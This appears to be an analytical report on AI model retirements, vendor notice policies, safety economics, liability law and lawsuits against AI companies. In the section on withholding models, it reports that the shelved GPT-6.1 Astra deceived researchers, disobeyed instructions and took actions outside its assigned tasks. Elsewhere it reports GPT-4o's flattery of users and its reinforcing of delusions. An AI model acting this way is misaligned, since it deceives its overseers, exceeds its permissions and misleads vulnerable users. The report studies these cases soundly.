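OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Within about a day, OpenAI agreed to restore GPT-4o for paying users. API customers had never lost access. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work, particularly creative work, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Altman promised them ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

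OpenAI gave subscribers 15 days' notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, announcing the retirement on 29 January 2026 and removing the model on 13 February. Organisations with Business, Enterprise or Edu plans could keep using it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

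Developers could keep using the versions for even longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and the company's later schedule list separate withdrawal dates for each main text version in the API. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, set its own dates.

| Where customers used GPT-4o | Notice given | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15 days | 13 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs on organisations' plans | 64 days | 3 April 2026 |
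| OpenAI's API, chatgpt-4o-latest | 3 months | 17 February 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, May 2024 version | 6 months | 23 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, August and November 2024 versions | 3 months | 14 January 2027 |
| Azure, last unmodified versions | Date set well in advance | 1 October 2026 |
| Azure, versions trained further on a customer's data | Date set well in advance | 1 October 2027 |

OpenAI ended API access only to chatgpt-4o-latest, the version of GPT-4o tuned for conversation in ChatGPT. The other versions continued, although the VentureBeat headline *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* suggests a complete shutdown.

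OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the January 2027 shutdown only three months ahead. It made the same announcement that day for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the schedule gives no such reason for these four models. A poster on the company's forum complained that the shutdown lacked the required notice.

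### Why OpenAI ended GPT-4o when it did

Safety was a plausible motive for retiring GPT-4o. OpenAI had already withdrawn an excessively flattering update to the model in April 2025, and it later faced lawsuits over the model. According to VentureBeat, a critic named Terre argued that GPT-4o tended to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. Terre saw the campaign to save it as evidence of the danger, because the model had influenced people so strongly that they resisted its retirement.

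Some of the dates fit this explanation. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from the product where people formed attachments to it, then ended the conversational API version four days later. The change probably improved safety, whatever the motive. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.2 had extra safeguards to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationships people had formed with GPT-4o.

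OpenAI left other versions of GPT-4o with developers for another 11 months, which it would have had little reason to do if it considered the model too dangerous to sell. A developer could use one of them to build a companion app for the same lonely users. OpenAI didn't mention safety among its reasons for retiring GPT-4o in its January announcement. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities people had asked for, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on more popular models. It also promised to make ChatGPT less "preachy".

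OpenAI's 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among paying customers because it was a share of all users, and free users couldn't choose the model after August 2025. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would equal 2% of paying ones. Fortune put the number of GPT-4o users at about 100,000, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. If they all paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would lose $2 million a month. Most would probably have stayed, so the likely loss was much smaller.

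The cost of running GPT-4o probably mattered too, though the published evidence for this is weak. KMJournal pointed out that OpenAI charged more for GPT-4o's input tokens than for GPT-5.1's, and the same for output tokens. That gave developers a reason to leave GPT-4o, and KMJournal reported that its API use had fallen significantly. But the higher price isn't evidence that GPT-4o cost OpenAI more to run. If the two models cost the same to run, the higher price would be a reason for OpenAI to keep GPT-4o.

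OpenAI reversed its first removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT within about a day, but carried out the second six months later despite protests. GPT-4o hadn't become obviously more dangerous in that time, but most users had moved to newer models, so OpenAI had fewer sales to lose. Falling use therefore explains the timing best. It also makes cost a stronger reason to withdraw a model, because fewer customers share the expense of keeping it available. The lawsuits may have strengthened the case for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but OpenAI hasn't published anything that shows how much.

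### How much notice customers get

Notice periods differ widely, even for the same model on different platforms.

| Seller | Notice for its main models | Access after the normal period | Exception for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | Dedicated capacity in some cases | Yes |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | None listed | None listed |
| Google's Gemini API | Varied from none to 3½ months in 2026 | None listed | None listed |
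| Microsoft Azure | End date usually set at launch, 18 months ahead | No extensions | Yes, for security or compliance |
| Amazon Bedrock, models launched before 7 September 2026 | At least 6 months | Private arrangements with the developer | None listed |
| Amazon Bedrock, later models | 6 months or 45 days | Private arrangements with the developer | For GPT-6.1 Sol, under OpenAI's terms |

OpenAI gives shorter notice for specialised models, with a minimum of three months, and may retire a preview model with about two weeks' notice. Anthropic gave roughly six months' notice for the retirements it announced in January and June 2025, but about two months' notice in all five of its 2026 announcements. It also publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model, which for Claude Fable 5.2 is a year after release.

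As of May 2026, Microsoft's policy gives customers the longest warning because they usually know the withdrawal date from the start. Azure stops accepting new customers for a model after 12 months and reminds existing ones at least 60 days before withdrawing it. A long planned life also makes a version's withdrawal depend less on how much it earns in its final months.

Google can withdraw models quickly. On 8 October 2026, it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash the same day. It had released the older model 56 days earlier, at an introductory price that was supposed to last until the end of December. In September, it had limited Gemini 2.5 to existing users to save capacity, and said it would keep serving the models "until further notice". It notified Gemini 2.5 Pro users on 2 November and switched them to another model four weeks later, according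 to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

Google Cloud's separate policy in May 2026 was to set a model's retirement date after releasing the next stable version and to block new access a month before that date. Customers could still be surprised. In *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, a business preparing to launch an application on Gemini 2.0 Flash had learned that the model would be retired in two months and asked what to do. The reply was that Google offered a replacement in the same price tier.

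Automatic replacement makes retirement much cheaper for the seller because customers who ignore the announcement stay, whereas an error message would force them to choose a new model and perhaps a new supplier. In the rule R + L > C + S, this reduces S, the sales forgone. It also moves customers off a flawed version quickly. But the replacement may behave differently in a task that a customer has carefully tested. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Pro users to 3.8 Flash, some existing software also needed changes to keep working.

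Moving customers to another version can raise revenue when the seller bills per token. Google plans to send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December 2026, nine weeks after Argon's release. Both cost $20 per million output tokens, but Google warns that Carbon may use more tokens on complex tasks. The output for a job that needed 20,000 tokens on Argon would cost 40 cents, or 52 cents if Carbon used 30% more tokens. A seller that charges a flat subscription would have to pay for the extra computing itself.

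The safety exceptions at OpenAI and Microsoft let those companies withdraw a model quickly without breaking their notice promises, but don't require them to do so. OpenAI's published lists for 2025 and 2026 don't attribute any retirement to its exception. Most entries give no reason, while those for groups of older GPT models cite declining use, reliability or making it easier to choose a model. Anthropic's retirement policy has no such exception, though its other terms may allow sudden withdrawal. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026 but still hadn't set a retirement date in December.

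### Paying extra to keep an old model

An AI company can't always end all access to a model by withdrawing it from its own service. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from its own API on 15 June 2026, but Amazon Bedrock kept it available until 14 October, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained available in three of Amazon's Asian regions until November 2026, more than a year after Anthropic retired it. People can keep using publicly released weights indefinitely.

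For models launched before 7 September 2026, Amazon lets the developer raise the price during the last part of the notice period. Customers get at least three months at the normal price and at least three more at the higher one. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a post on a personal blog, gives Amazon's higher price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice what Anthropic originally charged.

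Suppose 100 customers each pay $6,000 a month for an old model, and serving each one costs $3,000. The seller makes a monthly profit of $300,000. If it doubles the price and 60 customers move to a newer model, its profit from the old model rises to $360,000, while the old model handles 60% less work. The higher price reduces the harm that a flaw in the old model can do, but it also gives the seller a reason to keep offering that model to the remaining customers.

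AI sellers compare poorly with Microsoft, which charged extra for patches to a version of Windows that customers could run anyway. Customers who pay for extended access to an AI model get more time with the model, and OpenAI and Anthropic both call models that no longer receive updates "legacy". The host can still improve the filters around an old model, but a flaw in the weights will probably remain until the model is withdrawn. Extended access may be a reasonable purchase for customers who have tested the model and found it harmless in their own work, but it does not help outsiders whom the flaw could hurt.

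For newer models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* doesn't mention a higher price during the notice period, but it still allows customers to arrange continued access privately with the developer. Outsiders would find these arrangements harder to monitor than a published price, because they may not know that a retired version is still running.

### Withholding a model before anyone depends on it

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October. It was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1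 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

Holding the model back was expensive, but withdrawing it a year after release would probably have cost more. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a month. Delaying its release by two months would cost the seller $20 million. Withdrawing it later for two months would cost the same $20 million in sales, and if 5,000 businesses had built products on it by then, each might have to spend $10,000 switching to another model, or $50 million in total. Some of those customers would leave or demand compensation.

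OpenAI also had other new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A seller with only one competitive model would have found that decision harder. No customer lost a working product, and nobody had yet grown attached to GPT-6.1 Astra.

The faults would also have hurt the people paying for the model. A business that lets an AI model work unsupervised doesn't want it to lie about what it has done or open applications without permission. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, apart from any concern for outsiders. It would have had much less commercial reason to hold back a model that obeyed its customers perfectly, including those who wanted to use it for fraud.

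## Whether law and reputation matter more than the way a seller is paid

A fourth view is that the way a company is paid may have only a minor influence on its safety work. On this view, companies fix flaws and turn away abusers when harm could bring lawsuits, fines or bad press. X, for example, stopped Grok from undressing real people in images only after regulators in several countries had stepped in.

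The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Information Security and Externalities* that the best way to make a chief executive care about fixing security is "putting pressure on the balance sheet". He didn't want vendors to pay for everything, since attackers and careless network owners share the blame. Lawfare's five-part series *Bad Code* argued that ordinary users know too little about security to demand better software, and that the difficulty of writing sound code is a reason for liability rather than an excuse. The last part, published in The New Republic, disagrees with Daniel Geer, a security expert who would leave the costs of insecure code with its users.

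The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that AI developers should face strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless. He also wanted courts to award punitive damages after near misses, because a developer bankrupted by a catastrophe couldn't pay for it. For example, if an accident did $1 million of harm but had one chance in 1,000 of doing $10 billion, the expected harm from the larger disaster was $10 million. A court would add that sum to the damages for the actual accident.

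### When liability outweighs payment

Law and reputation determine L in the rule R + L > C + S. Suppose the earlier customer, who was worth $100,000 a year to the seller and cost outsiders $1 million, pays by the token. A fraudster who does the same harm on a $200 monthly subscription is worth only about $2,000. Investigating either one costs $20,000.

| Share of the harm that the seller bears | Per-token customer | Subscriber |
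|---|---|---|
| 1% | Keeps | Keeps |
| 5% | Keeps | Bans |
| 15% | Bans | Bans |

How customers pay affects the seller's decision to act only if the seller bears between 2.2% and 12% of the harm. Above that range, law and reputation give the seller a financial reason to act under either revenue model. Below it, the seller has no financial reason to act under either one. Fraud is so hard to trace to an AI model that sellers probably bear less than 2.2% of the harm it causes today. Whether a seller has a financial reason to act therefore depends largely on which harms the law holds it liable for.

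### Who should pay for insecure software

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies using a mathematical model in which customers who don't install patches endanger one another. Under these policies, the vendor would compensate customers for their losses, pay their costs of installing patches, or meet a government security standard. Which policy works best depends largely on how common zero-day attacks are, meaning attacks that exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch.

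Compensation, the policy closest to an ordinary lawsuit, does worst. According to August's summary of the research, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, it mostly lowers the combined benefit to vendor and customers because the vendor raises its price to limit how many people use the program. In the earlier example, 100 customers with unpatched copies lost a total of $10,000. A vendor that had to compensate them could cut its bill to $2,500 by raising the price until only half of them bought the program, but the other 50 would go without a program they wanted.

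Compensation can still help in the long run if zero-day attacks are rare enough and the vendor can invest in safer code, though even then a security standard may be better. If zero-day attacks are common and patches are fairly cheap to install, the best policy is to make the vendor pay part of the installation cost, for example by giving a discount to customers who patch promptly. *The effect of liability and patch release on software security* (2011) adds that the value of liability depends heavily on how customers' losses vary, while patches can help regardless of how losses vary if they are cheap to install or develop.

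A discount for patching would suit a company that sells weights, since its customers have to install corrections themselves. Black Forest Labs' terms instead allow it to charge for a corrected version. A company that hosts a model has no use for such a discount, because its customers don't have to install anything.

August and Tunca's case against compensation is weaker when the losses fall on people who aren't the seller's customers. In their model, society loses when a customer is priced out of the market, but it would gain if that customer were a fraudster. A seller liable to fraud victims would want fewer risky customers, although it might also turn away honest ones it couldn't distinguish from fraudsters.

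### How a weak safety standard can backfire

A government can also set a minimum standard. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They agree on how to share revenue, then the developer brings the model to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. Their profits are

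developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where δ is the developer's share of revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. Each further improvement costs more than the last.

The following figures adapt an example from the paper. The two companies share revenue equally, and r, c₀ and c₁ are each $100 million.

| Legal minimum | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
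|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | $24.5 million | $0.49 million |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | $25 million | $25 million |

In the second row, the law requires slightly less safety than the companies would have provided anyway. Because the specialist now has to reach 0.49 whatever happens, the developer spends nothing and leaves the specialist to pay for all the safety work. The product ends up less safe than it would have been without the law. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for the specialist has this effect whenever the two companies share revenue and costs rise in this way.

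The outcome in the third row is better for everybody. Without a law, the companies couldn't reach it by promising each other to do more safety work, because the specialist would gain by cutting back once the developer had spent its money. A legal standard that applies to both makes the promise binding. This may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

Tsoy concludes instead that weak standards never reduce safety investment. Two assumptions account for most of the disagreement. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a specialist with no legal minimum to meet adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done. A developer that skimps on safety therefore gets a less safe product that earns less, and a legal minimum removes that penalty. Tsoy assumes that firms make up for a provider's neglect even without a law, so a weak standard changes nothing.

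The two economic models also differ in when the companies divide the money. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on revenue shares before anyone invests, so the specialist's safety costs don't reduce the developer's share. In Tsoy's, the provider trains its AI first, then bargains over what the AI is worth to each firm after the firm's own safety costs. If the provider skimps on safety, it gets a lower fee. A seller that sets a new price for each AI release resembles Tsoy's provider, while one that has promised a customer future releases at a fixed price is closer to Laufer's developer. Long enterprise contracts may therefore be more vulnerable to a badly placed standard.

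In the earlier example from Tsoy's model, the provider trained on 100 examples, which were worth 10 of a firm's own, and each firm added 10 to reach the 20 it wanted. A legal minimum of 15 for the finished product would change nothing. A minimum of 30 would make each firm add 20, and the firms would pass part of the cost back to the provider by bargaining for lower fees. If the minimum were high enough, firms might stop using the AI or the provider might leave the market.

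A rule that applies only to the provider may also improve safety less than it appears to. If the law required the provider to train on 225 examples, which are as effective as 15 of a firm's own, each firm would add 5 of its own and the product would be no safer. Only a requirement above 400 examples would make it safer. The smaller requirement would still save money, because the provider's training serves every firm.

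Tsoy also considers liability for accidents. Dividing an existing liability differently between the provider and the firms doesn't affect safety, because a provider that has to pay more charges more. New liability can increase safety investment if training prevents most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly reduces profits and leaves less reason to invest. For the fraud victims in the earlier examples, whether anyone in the chain has to compensate them matters more than which company the law names.

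Both models assume that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the standard. The Claude break-ins show how hard measurement can be, since Anthropic needed weeks to understand its own models' behaviour.

### What bad publicity costs

Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, describe a vendor's loss from a published flaw as

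cost of patching + λ × users' losses

where λ is the share of users' losses that the vendor bears through lost sales, damaged reputation or legal liability. They measured how investors judged that loss in 146 announcements about 18 vendors over about five years. On the day of an announcement, the vendor's shares lost an average of 0.63% relative to what the wider market would have predicted, or $860 million.

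The dollar figure implies an average company value of about $137 billion, so it must mostly reflect very large vendors such as Microsoft. A vendor worth $1 billion would lose about $6 million. That sum could pay for a good deal of repair work, but a manager might hardly notice the fall, because software shares often move by more than 0.6% on an ordinary day. Shareholders also bear the loss, and no cash leaves the company.

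The extra loss from having no patch is more likely to change what vendors do. Vendors lost another 0.8% if they had no patch ready, which is $8 million for the $1 billion company. If a patch costs $1 million, it is worth having ready. But the shares fall only after somebody publishes the flaw, so a vendor can also protect its share price by keeping quiet. Investors didn't punish vendors more when an outsider found the flaw than when the vendor did, so a vendor that kept quiet risked no extra penalty if an outsider found it.

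These flaws threatened the vendors' own customers, who could take their business elsewhere. Investors may not worry about a model that helps criminals defraud strangers unless they expect lawsuits or new laws.

Publicity can change how organisations behave without involving customers or investors. In a field study, Tang and Whinston (2020) found that publicly listing and ranking organisations with negligent security reduced the negligence, even among organisations that weren't on the list (cited in Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026, *Merchants of vulnerabilities*). A similar ranking of AI hosts by how quickly they deal with reported abuse would put pressure on all of them, whatever they charge for.

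Vendors can also reduce the effect of publicity through bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws privately and waiting to publish them while the vendor works on a repair. Gal-Or and colleagues model such programmes and find that, where feasible, they increase the vendor's profit, partly because well-meaning hackers find more of the severe flaws before criminals do. But users may remain exposed to a flaw without knowing it, and in the model the vendor also releases its software earlier.

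### The laws in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product won't have to prove that its maker was careless. Januschewsky (2026) explained in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the maker can be liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply security updates while it controls the software. Member states have to write the directive into national law, and by 4 December Austria's government hadn't sent a bill to parliament.

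The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss. So someone whom a chatbot encourages to self-harm may have a claim, while the victim of a romance scam probably doesn't. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses if its AI agent makes a mistake, and the directive would allow this.

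A host can always update its model, so it can't easily escape responsibility for leaving a dangerous flaw in place. A seller of model weights may not escape responsibility either, because the directive treats the ability to supply updates as a form of control, and a contract can't take away an injured person's rights. Terms that promise no maintenance, like those of Black Forest Labs, bind the customer but not a stranger whom the product injures. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable as the maker, even if it rents the underlying model. If the agent costs that company money, the company has to rely on its contract with the model's developer to recover it.

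The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with security flaws in products that connect to other devices or networks. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, makers had to start reporting flaws that attackers were exploiting from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027 they must also provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. The law covers software that customers install, probably including licensed weights, but it covers an online service only if a product needs that service to work. So a company that sells a model's weights may be legally required to patch the model when a company selling API access to the same model is not.

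The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they must assign responsibility for overseeing and monitoring risks and give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This requirement comes closer than the other rules to setting a minimum budget for safety work.

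The EU has both relaxed and tightened other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, until December 2027 and in some cases August 2028, as Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. It also added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

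California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report and was due to apply from 1 January 2027. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so ordinary fraud falls far below the threshold. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is little for a company with billions in revenue. The published plans may matter more than the fines, because journalists and courts can compare them with what a company does.

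| Law | Hosted model | Licensed weights | Free weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Covered | Covered | Exempt if the release isn't commercial |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mostly outside | Probably covered | Exempt if the release isn't commercial |
| AI Act, most capable models | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The exemptions protect volunteers better than companies. Moonshot releases weights partly to attract business, so it would struggle to describe the release as non-commercial. The AI Act also excuses developers of less capable open-source models from some paperwork, but licences with revenue thresholds, such as Mistral AI's, probably don't qualify as open source. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed proposals for software liability and found relative agreement on how to treat open-source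 developers, but much more disagreement about patches.

These laws apply differently depending on whether a release is commercial, how capable the model is, how large the developer is and, in one case, whether customers install the product. None of them distinguishes between charging by token and charging by subscription. If legal risk became the main reason for safety work, the difference between selling access and selling weights would still matter, but the type of fee would matter much less.

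Europe may still strengthen its AI liability rules, although the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The directive would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning blame when several companies contribute to one product. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that lawmakers were split over reviving such rules, and that a Green member dismissed the worry about innovation by arguing that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative.

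### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed after lawsuits

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters and earns money from subscriptions and advertising. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of its chatbots. On the same day, the company announced new protections for minors and a pop-up that directs users at risk to a crisis line. It must have begun building these before the suit, though it may have known that the suit was coming.

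Two Texas families sued Character.AI on 9 December 2024. Three days later the company announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls. The suit can explain the timing of the announcement better than it can explain the work itself.

The most expensive change came much later, on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. It had resisted that step for a year while families were suing it. In May, a federal judge had allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, and two senators had proposed a ban for minors the day before the announcement. Liability and political pressure evidently mattered, but they came too close together for anyone to separate their effects. The company agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January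 2026.

The timing of OpenAI's changes makes the effect of a lawsuit easier to judge. On 4 August 2025, the company announced break reminders and work on recognising distress. On 26 August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him explore methods of suicide. The lawsuit can't have caused the earlier changes, although OpenAI may already have feared such cases. On 2 September the company promised parental controls within a month, and it launched them on 29 September. The lawsuit probably sped up those controls, even if OpenAI had already considered them.

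OpenAI argued in court that Raine had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. A company can deny liability in this way and still change its product to avoid further lawsuits.

Neither company changed its revenue model in these months, so such a change can't explain the new protections. This is some of the best evidence for the fourth view, but it comes from cases with an identifiable victim, a grieving family and a written record of the conversations. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster who used a chatbot usually has no such record, so the company that sold the chatbot has less to fear.

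### Rules that competitors share

A company that adopts a burdensome rule alone may lose customers without making anyone safer, as Anthropic feared when it began requiring customers to let it store their data. A law that binds every seller removes that risk, but it works less well if customers can switch to an open-weight model run by a careless host or on their own machines.

Sellers could also agree on a common rule, but American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, though the society argued that cheap work would endanger the public. The court held that the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous.

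In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

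The suit doesn't make every common safety rule illegal. Companies may adopt the same rule, even after watching a competitor do so, as long as they don't agree with each other to do so. An agreement to delay new models restricts what customers can buy, so it is legally riskier than a shared format for reporting flaws. The risk of a joint promise to refuse zero data retention would fall in between, since it would take away a contract term that many customers want.

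Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers may advise against meetings that a plaintiff could later call a conspiracy. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption for AI safety but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can more safely ask lawmakers for a common rule, because American law generally protects joint lobbying, even by competitors who would profit from the result.
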